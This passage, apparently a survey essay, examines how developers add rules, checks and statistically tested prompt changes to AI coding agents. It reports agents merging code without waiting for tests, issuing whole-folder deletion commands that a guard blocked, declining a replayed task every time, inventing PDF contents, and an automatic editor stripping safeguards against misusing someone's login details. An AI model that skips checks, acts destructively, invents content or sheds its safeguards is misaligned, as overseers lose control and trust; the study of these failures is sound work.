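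Forsythe, another developer, makes the argument at more length. An agent was still importing an outdated module three weeks after the team had dealt with the problem, because the explanation was in a closed code review that no agent would read. The team began writing a rule, with its reason, after each project-specific mistake. Forsythe says the mistakes covered by these rules stopped recurring within two weeks, but gives no counts.

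Claude Code's own developers worked in a similar way. According to InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026), each team at Anthropic kept a CLAUDE.md file to record Claude's mistakes, and Boris Cherny, who created the tool, often added to it while reviewing colleagues' code. In its official documentation, however, Anthropic advises users to add an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, to keep the file under 200 lines, and to remove outdated or conflicting instructions periodically.

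An agent without memory will keep making a mistake as often as before, but the argument from memory gives no way to tell whether that is every other run or one run in a thousand. Waiting for a second occurrence helps only if the developer considers how many runs came between the two. At the shop's 200 runs a week, a mistake with a 1-in-1,000 chance per run will happen a second time after about ten weeks on average.

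Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes the opposite experience. After many incidents, each followed by a rule, the project's CLAUDE.md had grown to over 500 lines, and Claude still merged code without waiting for the tests. A date-handling bug that stopped concert listings from going live kept returning. A few days after adding the rule "verify runtime behavior, not just code correctness," Meiklejohn found the bug again, but this instance was left over from an incomplete repair that apparently predated the rule, so it does not show that the rule failed. Meiklejohn then added four tests that run the code against a real database.

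The accounts may differ because the rules were of different kinds. Hashimoto and Forsythe mostly wrote down facts about a project that any model would have to be given, such as the right command or the current module. Meiklejohn's rules often asked for general good conduct, so the agent had to recognize when they applied. None of the three counted how often the mistakes happened before and after adding the rules.

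### One repository's failures over six weeks

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did keep count. For six weeks in September and October 2026, three agent tools worked daily on a private repository of text files and small scripts for job applications, language study and personal paperwork. The policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check after any mistake that could plausibly happen again, and log the reason.

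The resulting ledger lists 118 failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed 23 with a new or edited rule, 38 with code such as a check or a script, and the other 57 only by correcting the affected document. Even under this policy, nearly half of the failures produced no new rule or check.

The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the fixes and did not recur after 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, in 53 cases because the study ended less than a week after the fix. Recurrences make up 83% of the 47 known outcomes. That figure overstates how often fixes failed, because one repeat at any time counted as a recurrence, while a failure counted as gone only after at least seven days without a repeat. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi does not break the recurrences down by type of fix, so the ledger cannot show whether rules or code worked better.

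The largest group was 48 failures in which a document had gone out of date, although two audits on a single day found 35 of them. A typical document stated how many skills the repository contained, which became wrong when someone added a skill. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that must change together, then one for wrong counts, then one for the names of retired scripts. Each check stopped the pattern it covered, but within one to nine days a different kind of outdated statement appeared.

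In Deming's terms, these failures had a common cause. The repository stated the same facts in several places, and the files those facts described kept changing. The checks dealt with the effects one at a time. Keeping fewer counts and names in the documents would have reduced the cause.

Some of the code fixes caused new failures. To stop agents from editing old copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a timer that synchronised the laptop with the server. The timer set aside and restored unfinished edits 197 times, sometimes creating conflicts while an agent was working. A guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted such a command. In 74 recorded sessions, the guard also stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders.

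The repository's rule text tripled, from 4,921 words to 15,122. A size limit shortened the main rule file, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi moved rules into other files. The total kept growing until a manual clean-up, and then grew again. If the 23 rule fixes had produced all of the growth, each would have added an average of more than 400 words, so most of the new text probably came from other sources.

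### Replaying five failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then tested whether five of the fixes still made a difference. For each fix, he prepared one copy of the repository as it stood just before the fix and another with only that fix added. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy. The table shows how often the failure occurred.

| Original failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
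|---|---|---|---|
| Left skill counts out of date | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that had since been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a reset command | Guard that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

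The stale counts were the only failure that recurred. Without the check, the agent added the new skill but left one or two counts wrong every time. When the check was in place, it rejected the agent's changes and printed the lines that were wrong and the correct number, and the agent fixed them.

Three of the replays could not show whether a fix was still needed. In the cover-letter test, both copies kept a written ban on long dashes, so the test could not measure the ban's effect. No draft contained a dash, so the check had nothing to catch. In the reset test, no run tried the dangerous command, so nothing triggered the guard.

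The time-estimate test failed because the agent declined the task all six times. It took the date from the computer's clock, which made the deadlines in the old repository look imminent, and a different rule required it to stop and ask before doing non-essential work near a deadline. That rule is also why the stale-count test is missing its third run.

Only the replay of the reversed decision therefore both removed a written rule and reached the situation the rule was for. The agent read the newest log entry first in all six runs, with or without the rule.

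Older models gave two further results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did attempt the time estimates, and its figure was at least twice the actual time in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. Claude Sonnet 5 used a long dash in one letter and removed it after the automatic check rejected the letter.

Three runs are very few. A failure that happens on 10% of runs will be absent from all three 73% of the time, and one that happens on 63% of runs will be absent 5% of the time. The stale-count result is also inconclusive as a count. If the check had no effect, the three failures among those five runs would all occur in the runs without it one time in ten. The better evidence is that the agent made the error, the check reported it, and the agent then fixed it.

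There are at least three possible reasons why a failure does not return. The newer model may no longer make the mistake, as the title of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's paper, *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, suggests. The reconstructed task may lack whatever triggered the mistake. Or the original failure may have been rare bad luck that never needed a rule. The original failures happened with Claude Opus models in a different agent tool, Antigravity, and the main replay used neither. Running the original model on the reconstructed task would help, because frequent failures would rule out both bad luck and a missing trigger.

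### Replay as a way to retire rules

The method is more useful than these results because it is cheap. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each. For the same money, a maintainer could run one task 30 times without its rule. If all 30 runs passed, the failure rate would probably be below 10% (the upper limit of a 95% interval).

A developer can re-run a fresh failure, as in the shop example, to help decide whether to write a rule, and a maintainer can later replay an old failure without its rule to help decide whether to keep it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary and a date to retest the rule. A replay covers only the saved situation, so runs without a failure are a poor reason to remove a guard that is easy to keep and protects against a rare but severe failure.

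Anthropic has retired instructions on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations could have failed to detect small losses, just as Anthropic's first tests failed to detect the harm done by its April limit on answer length. Willison, introducing a talk with the Claude Code team, notes that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer recommended for the newer models.

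The advice to users also changed. The newsletter writer Hills quotes Cherny telling an audience to delete their CLAUDE.md every six months. Deleting the file can remove useful instructions along with outdated ones, as can the rewrites of instruction files in public repositories. A better model may no longer need a reminder to check its work, but it still can't identify which module a team has stopped using unless the code or another document shows it.

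### A small business's failures over five months

The second record, *It's Not a Missing Rule*, comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business. About a dozen AI agents with different roles handled its website, data, security and customer relations, and shared documents were their only memory between sessions. For months, the owners added a rule after each error. They then had language models search about 4,000 recorded conversations, from February to July 2026, for failures that someone or something had caught.

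| What went wrong | Conversations found by keyword (795 failures) | All other conversations (1,118 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had not received the rule or fact | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| It had the rule without the context that would trigger it | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| It had both but did not recognise that the rule applied | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| It recognised the rule and did something else | 12.1% | 12.7% |

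The business concluded that it should stop responding to failures with a new rule by default, since a new rule could address only a few percent of them. It advises others to classify their last twenty failures before writing another rule.

The finer categories are uncertain, because a transcript often doesn't show whether an agent failed to recognise a rule or recognised it and ignored it. The evidence the models quoted fully supported only 44% of their labels. The low share of failures attributed to missing rules held up better when a stronger model regraded a sample. But that share depends on how broadly someone reads the existing rules, since a rule such as "verify before you answer" could be read as covering almost any failure.

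The rules may have prevented many failures even if few of the recorded failures involved a missing rule. Suppose a situation arises 1,000 times, and a rule reduces the failure rate from 9% to 3%, so that there are 30 failures instead of 90. Someone who studied only those 30 would find that the agent had the rule every time, although the rule had prevented 60 others. The table therefore supports the advice against adding more rules of the same kind, but it does not support removing existing ones.

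The report's most striking count has a related problem. On 19 occasions, agents started to work out something the business already knew. A person caught 14 of these, automatic checks caught 5, and written rules telling the agents to search first caught none. The business found the 19 cases by searching for a person's corrections. When a written rule works, there is nothing to correct, so this method could not have found a success for the rules. A correction added to the report after publication explains this and says that the business has since seen rules work. Meiklejohn's statement that Claude's saved notes had prevented zero mistakes has the same weakness.

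The business also ran a controlled comparison, with 192 replays of real failures across three models, with and without the relevant rule. The strongest model failed 9% of the time without the rule and 3% with it. If the six groups were equal in size, that is three failures out of 32 compared with one out of 32, a difference that could easily be luck.

The report also goes further than its data when it concludes that better models did not reduce failures to recognise a rule. Such failures made up about 79% of the total under each of three successive models, but their number could have fallen while their share stayed the same.

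The business now puts more of its effort into automatic checks. Its web-fetching tool invented the contents of PDF files, and written warnings about this failed three times. The problem ended when the business blocked the fetching of PDFs. Another check searches the existing documents whenever an agent is about to write a research paper, and holds the paper back until the agent names the earlier work. Only about one in eight warnings from the checks on writing is correct, and the business accepts the false alarms.

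### Rule, tool or automatic check

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) measured the difference between written rules and checks on a larger scale. Language models turned the instruction files of 12 software projects into 788 checks, most of them small programs. Some checks blocked forbidden commands, and others inspected the code an agent had written. An agent based on GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks under three conditions, two of which included up to five rounds of feedback.

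| Condition | Final code without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Written rules and an AI reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Written rules and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased in favour of the checks, because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to grade the results. The checks also made mistakes. People examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and judged 83% to be real. The gain in solved tasks is more persuasive because an independent set of tests measured it. The agent solved 13 more tasks out of 300 with the checks, a difference that luck alone would produce about 3% of the time. The AI reviewer had the same number of rounds and brought no gain, so extra attempts alone do not explain the difference.

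When Lin and colleagues tested the parts of a harness separately, the long-term memory raised the score most, by 5.6 points, and the new tools raised it by 3.3. Only the new prompt lowered it, by 2.3 points. The memory was also text, so the prompt's result doesn't show that text is the wrong place for a fix. The memory contained 12 lessons about particular situations, while the prompt contained 79 lines of general working discipline. The score differences are all small enough to be luck, but they fit the developers' accounts, in which specific facts seemed to help more than general advice.

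A written instruction is therefore suitable when the agent lacks a fact it can use immediately, such as which test command to run. A tool is better when the agent knows what to do but has no reliable way to do it. For example, Hashimoto's screenshot script lets the agent see whether a change to the display worked.

An automatic check suits a requirement that a program can test exactly, such as whether a stated count matches the number of files. Anthropic gives similar advice because Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context and may not follow it. By contrast, a "hook" is a command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, whatever the model does. Sometimes the hook can also make the correction. InfoQ reports that Claude's code was usually well formatted but occasionally failed the project's automatic tests, so Cherny had a formatting program run after every edit.

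Checks also avoid much of the harm that patching can do, because an accurate check, unlike a new rule, changes only the runs in which the error has occurred. Adding one after a single failure is therefore less risky. A check that is too broad can still do harm, like the one that stopped Zhao and colleagues' agent from fixing any bugs. Sharma's system interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" (a program for installing software) into a block on three similar programs throughout the project, even if whoever wrote the rule meant only one folder.

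Many requirements are too vague to check exactly. When a rule concerns the purpose of a piece of code, Sharma's system uses a language model to assess the code and issues a warning instead of blocking the change. In the calligraphy business, people still caught between 57% and 63% of recorded failures.

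## Statistical tests for accepting a prompt change

Many prompt changes aim at something no automatic check can test exactly, such as better judgement. Developers usually decide whether to keep such a change by running the agent on some test tasks and seeing whether the score rises. But Zeng and colleagues found that single runs identified the better of two changes no more often than a coin toss would.

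Keeping every change that raises the score leads to many false acceptances. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and the two get different results on 8 of 40 test tasks. Each version is equally likely to win each of those eight. They tie overall 27% of the time, so the new version scores higher and is accepted 36% of the time. A larger test set raises this rate because ties become rarer. With 80 disagreements, the rate is 46%.

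### Betting on the new version

ZayxShawn's test, PACE, requires stronger evidence than a higher score. It works like a series of bets:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same task.
2. If both pass or both fail, ignore the task, because it does not help to decide which version is better.
3. If only one passes, bet half of the current stake on the new version. The stake starts at 1. A win multiplies it by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
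4. Accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable risk of accepting a change that is no better. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

With α at 0.05, a change passes when the stake reaches 20. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 with each win. If the change wins every disagreement, the stake is 17.1 after seven wins and 25.6 after eight, so the change passes at the eighth. Two losses would cut the stake to a quarter, so the wins would have to multiply it by 80. Ten wins multiply it by 58 and eleven by 86, so the change would need eleven.

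| Losses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

### Looking at the results after every task

A conventional test requires the tester to fix the number of tasks in advance. If the tester instead applies a test at the 5% level after each of ten equal-sized batches and stops at the first significant result, they will report a difference between two equally good versions about 19% of the time.

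With the betting test, the tester can check the result after every task. If the new version is no better than the old one, each bet is at best fair, so the average final stake over many repetitions of the whole test cannot exceed 1, no matter when the tester stops. Suppose a worthless change reaches a stake of 20 in a fraction q of the repetitions, and the tester stops each time it does. Those repetitions add at least 20q to the average, which is at most 1, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games.

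The tester can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, PACE needed about 18% fewer test runs than the rule of keeping any prompt that scored higher.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately. If an automatic editor proposes 100 worthless changes, PACE may accept five on average. With 20 independent proposals, the chance of at least one false acceptance can be as high as 64%.

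*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a design that limits the risk for the whole series of changes. Building on an earlier system called the Statistical Gödel Machine, it sets one error budget and gives each proposed change a share. The shares have to shrink as proposals accumulate. One simple schedule gives the k-th change α/(k(k + 1)), so the shares never add up to more than α. With α at 0.05, the tenth change would need a stake of 2,200, or 19 wins in a row. Sengupta left this test out of the live programming experiments because it took too long to run, so those experiments do not show how well it works.

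ZayxShawn tried a related correction for repeated testing and found it too cautious. In one setting, the correction missed an improvement of more than 50 points.

PACE also can't detect a change that helps only on the test tasks, such as the rule in LiveMathematicianBench to prefer one kind of answer. The new version is better on those tasks, so accepting it would be correct by PACE's standard.

### Results with small models

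ZayxShawn tested PACE on school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another language model proposed one prompt edit per round, and the acceptance rule used 40 problems. ZayxShawn then compared the prompt versions on 120 new problems and counted an acceptance as false if accuracy had not risen.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the editor could make one large improvement by removing it. In the other, the starting prompt had no such instruction, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run.

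| Experiment | Model size | Changes accepted per run, any higher score | Share that were false | Changes accepted per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| Harmful instruction | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No large gain available | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large gain available | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large gain available | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

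With PACE, false acceptances fell from between 30% and 100% of accepted changes to almost none. When the prompt contained a harmful instruction, PACE accepted only its removal. The results were similar on a second set of mathematics problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

All of the roughly 13 changes accepted per run for the largest model were false acceptances, but its accuracy did not change, so most of them were probably harmless rewording. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. In the experiment with the harmful instruction, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points under PACE and an average of 54 under the looser rule. Results under the looser rule varied widely because it sometimes also accepted a damaging change.

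A simpler paired test, with the number of tasks fixed in advance, did almost as well as PACE in these experiments. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing both versions on the same tasks and requiring strong evidence. PACE's betting method mainly reduces the number of runs and removes the need to choose the number of tasks in advance.

The experiments leave a lot untested. The models were small, came from one family and answered short questions, whereas most agents use tools over many steps. One program proposed all the edits, and each result comes from only three to five runs. The improvement that PACE had to detect was also very large.

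### The price of a strict test

If PACE uses each of 40 tasks once, it accepts a change only if the change wins at least eight more tasks than it loses, which means raising the score by at least 20 points. ZayxShawn repeated one experiment with a milder harmful instruction, and removing that instruction raised the score by about 18 points. The rule of keeping any change that raised the score gained all 18 points, although 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful. PACE gained 14 points on average, about what it would gain if it found the improvement in four out of five runs.

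Running more tasks does not always help PACE detect a real improvement, because it bets half its stake on each task where the two versions disagree. Suppose a change wins on 12% of tasks and loses on 8%, a real gain of 4 points, so that it wins 60% of the disagreements. Each loss halves the stake, but each win increases it by only half, so over time the stake shrinks unless the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. PACE would accept this change less than half the time, however many tasks it used. Betting a fifth of the stake instead would eventually detect the gain, after about 150 disagreements, or 750 tasks. The smaller bet would be slower to accept large improvements, since even a change that won every disagreement would need 17 wins instead of 8.

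Other strict tests have the same weakness. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) applied a conventional paired test to batches of 40 tasks. The test accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while the rule of keeping any higher score accepted it in 96%. A gain of that size is three tasks out of 40, but the paired test requires at least five wins and no losses. Raising the permitted risk of a false acceptance from 5% to 20% increased the test's acceptance rate to 54%.

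The alternative is to run the agent many more times. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that an 80% chance of detecting a gain requires 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. They also estimated the runs needed for larger gains and at a stricter significance level, for the same chance of detection. The table's last column counts the attempts by both versions on the 500 tasks.

| Real gain | Runs of the test set per version, 5% level | Runs per version, 0.1% level | Total attempts, 5% level |
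|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 2 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 20 | 9,000 |
| 1 point | 36 | 77 | 36,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Using a smaller test set doesn't reduce the total, because each pass through it gives a noisier result. At 200 runs a week, the shop's agent would take 45 weeks to complete the 9,000 runs needed to detect a 2-point gain. The stricter level in the third column matters to anyone who tests many changes and wants few false acceptances across all of them.

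It takes fewer runs to screen several changes on a few tasks and then test only the one that scores best on new tasks. Nguyen (2026) did this three times with a small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*. Each screen used 48 tasks with two attempts at each, and the follow-up tests used 72 or 128 new tasks with four attempts at each.

| What changed | Variants screened | Leader's gain in the screen | Gain on new tasks |
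|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| How the agent edits files | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| An added agent step | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

None of the three passed. All five variants had beaten the original agent in the first screen, but this was weak evidence because they were all compared with the same unusually low score. Even if all the variants had been equal to the original, the best of the five would have led by 2.4 points on average.

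The third change may be a real improvement. Its gain was large enough for Nguyen's rule, but the rule also required evidence that the gain would hold in other code repositories, and that evidence was slightly too weak. The new version did better on 24 tasks and worse on 11. If PACE had bet on those 35 disagreements, the final stake would have been 8.2, well short of 20, though a lucky early streak could have taken it to 20 before then. Nguyen had estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a real gain of the required size only about half the time. Such tests also use up tasks, and Nguyen's experiments used 479 of the 579 suitable ones.

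### Checking that solved tasks still pass

PACE weighs wins against losses, so it would accept a change that fixes eleven tasks and breaks two. A team that cares more about keeping what already works can add a regression guard, which rejects a change that breaks too many previously solved tasks.

*Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of broken tasks that such a guard allowed. The agent learned four types of question one after another. For each earlier type, the guard used 80 sample questions that the editor could not see. A change had to improve performance on the current type, and it could break no more than the permitted number of sample questions that the agent had been answering correctly. Forgetting is the average drop, across the earlier types, from the agent's best score to its final score.

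| Broken samples allowed | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 63.5% | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 62.0% | 2.0 points |
| No limit | 60.1% | 3.5 points |

Forgetting rose steadily as the limit on broken samples became looser. The evidence that a limit of one is best is much weaker, because almost all of its advantage over a limit of zero came from two of the four question types. In the researchers' other tests, having no limit beat a limit of zero by about 5 points on one series of text tasks and lost to it by about 1 point on a series of image tasks.

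As in the Telecom run, a limit of zero failures on solved tasks would usually reject even an added blank line, because of noise. If the unchanged agent passes each of 80 solved tasks 98% of the time, a limit of three would accept the blank line 92% of the time. A team can choose a limit by first running the unchanged agent several times and counting how many solved tasks it fails in each run.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares an automatic editor that has a regression guard with two that do not. Each editor improved an agent on 12 command-line tasks. The researchers tested the improved agent on those tasks and 10 new ones, then let the editor work on all 22.

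| Editor | First 12 tasks | All 22, before further editing | All 22, after further editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| With regression guard | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly through lessons about particular tasks, which may explain why its first gain did not extend to new tasks. The editor with the guard came first every time, but the agents attempted each task only twice, and its final lead over GEPA was 34 successes to 32, out of 44 attempts each. The editors also differed in ways other than the guard; for example, GEPA could change only the prompt. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the editor they preferred, did not test it without its guard, so the guard's contribution is unknown.

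A regression guard protects only what its tasks measure. In an experiment by So and colleagues, an agent had four written safeguards against using another person's login details. Either of two of these safeguards could prevent the misuse alone, so deleting one made no visible difference while the other remained. An automatic editor then proposed deleting one safeguard at a time. Five of six runs ended with an unprotected agent when any higher score was enough to accept a deletion, compared with none when deletions had to pass the paired test.

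The paired test failed in a second setting, where the safeguards used steps the agent needed for its work. Deleting them actually raised the success rate, so the test accepted many of the deletions. More data made this worse. When one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 points, all six runs with 20-task batches kept their protection, and all six with 40-task batches lost it. Preventing the editor from changing safety rules solved the problem. Testing each remaining safeguard with another one removed also worked, because it showed whether the agent still had a backup.

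### Pooling failures before editing

Another safeguard is to collect many runs before writing any edits, as *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. A language model then studies each failure separately and proposes a patch only if it can explain the cause. The system merges the patches in groups, keeping advice that recurs and dropping advice that fits only one case. In one set of 323 patches, each of the four most common procedures had support from between 16% and 55% of the patches. A fault that affects many runs produces many similar patches, so this method looks for common causes, much as Deming recommended.

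Ni and colleagues compared merging all the patches at once with editing after every failure or after every four failures. All three versions started from the same human-written instructions for spreadsheet work and used the same recorded failures. The table shows the share of 200 held-out tasks that two models solved, averaged over three repetitions.

| Method | Larger model | Smaller model | Time to produce the instructions |
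|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 48.3% | 9.7% | None |
| Edit after every failure | 61.8% | 26.0% | About 60 minutes |
| Edit after every four failures | 59.0% | 26.2% | About 15 minutes |
| Merge all patches at once | 65.8% | 27.0% | About 3 minutes |

Pooling was much faster and somewhat better for the larger model. For the smaller model the differences were negligible, and editing after every failure did slightly better on two other spreadsheet scores. Editing after every failure also improved greatly on the original instructions, which is expected when an agent still has large fixed faults. One of the common procedures was to recalculate formulas and read back the results, so some of the gain may come from the kind of grading fault that Zeng and colleagues found in this benchmark.

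The comparison tests one-at-a-time editing under easier conditions than real use. All the failures came from the agent with its original instructions, so no edit had to fix a failure caused by an earlier edit, as developers' edits often must in practice. The comparison therefore tests only how best to combine lessons from a fixed set of failures.

In another experiment, Ni and colleagues tested patches separately and repeatedly added whichever one scored best on 32 validation tasks. The score rose at first, then levelled off below the score from merging all the patches. Some patches broke tasks that the agent had been solving, and others repeated advice it already had. A more elaborate search over combinations of patches beat merging all of them in most comparisons, but it required running the agent on the validation tasks for every combination tried.

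Waiting for a pool of failures, requiring a stake of 20, and requiring that a set of old tasks still pass all resemble a dead band, because each keeps the current prompt in place until the case for changing it is strong enough. The best pool size is uncertain, since the editor Zheng and colleagues tested did better with 20 tasks per round than with 10 or 80.
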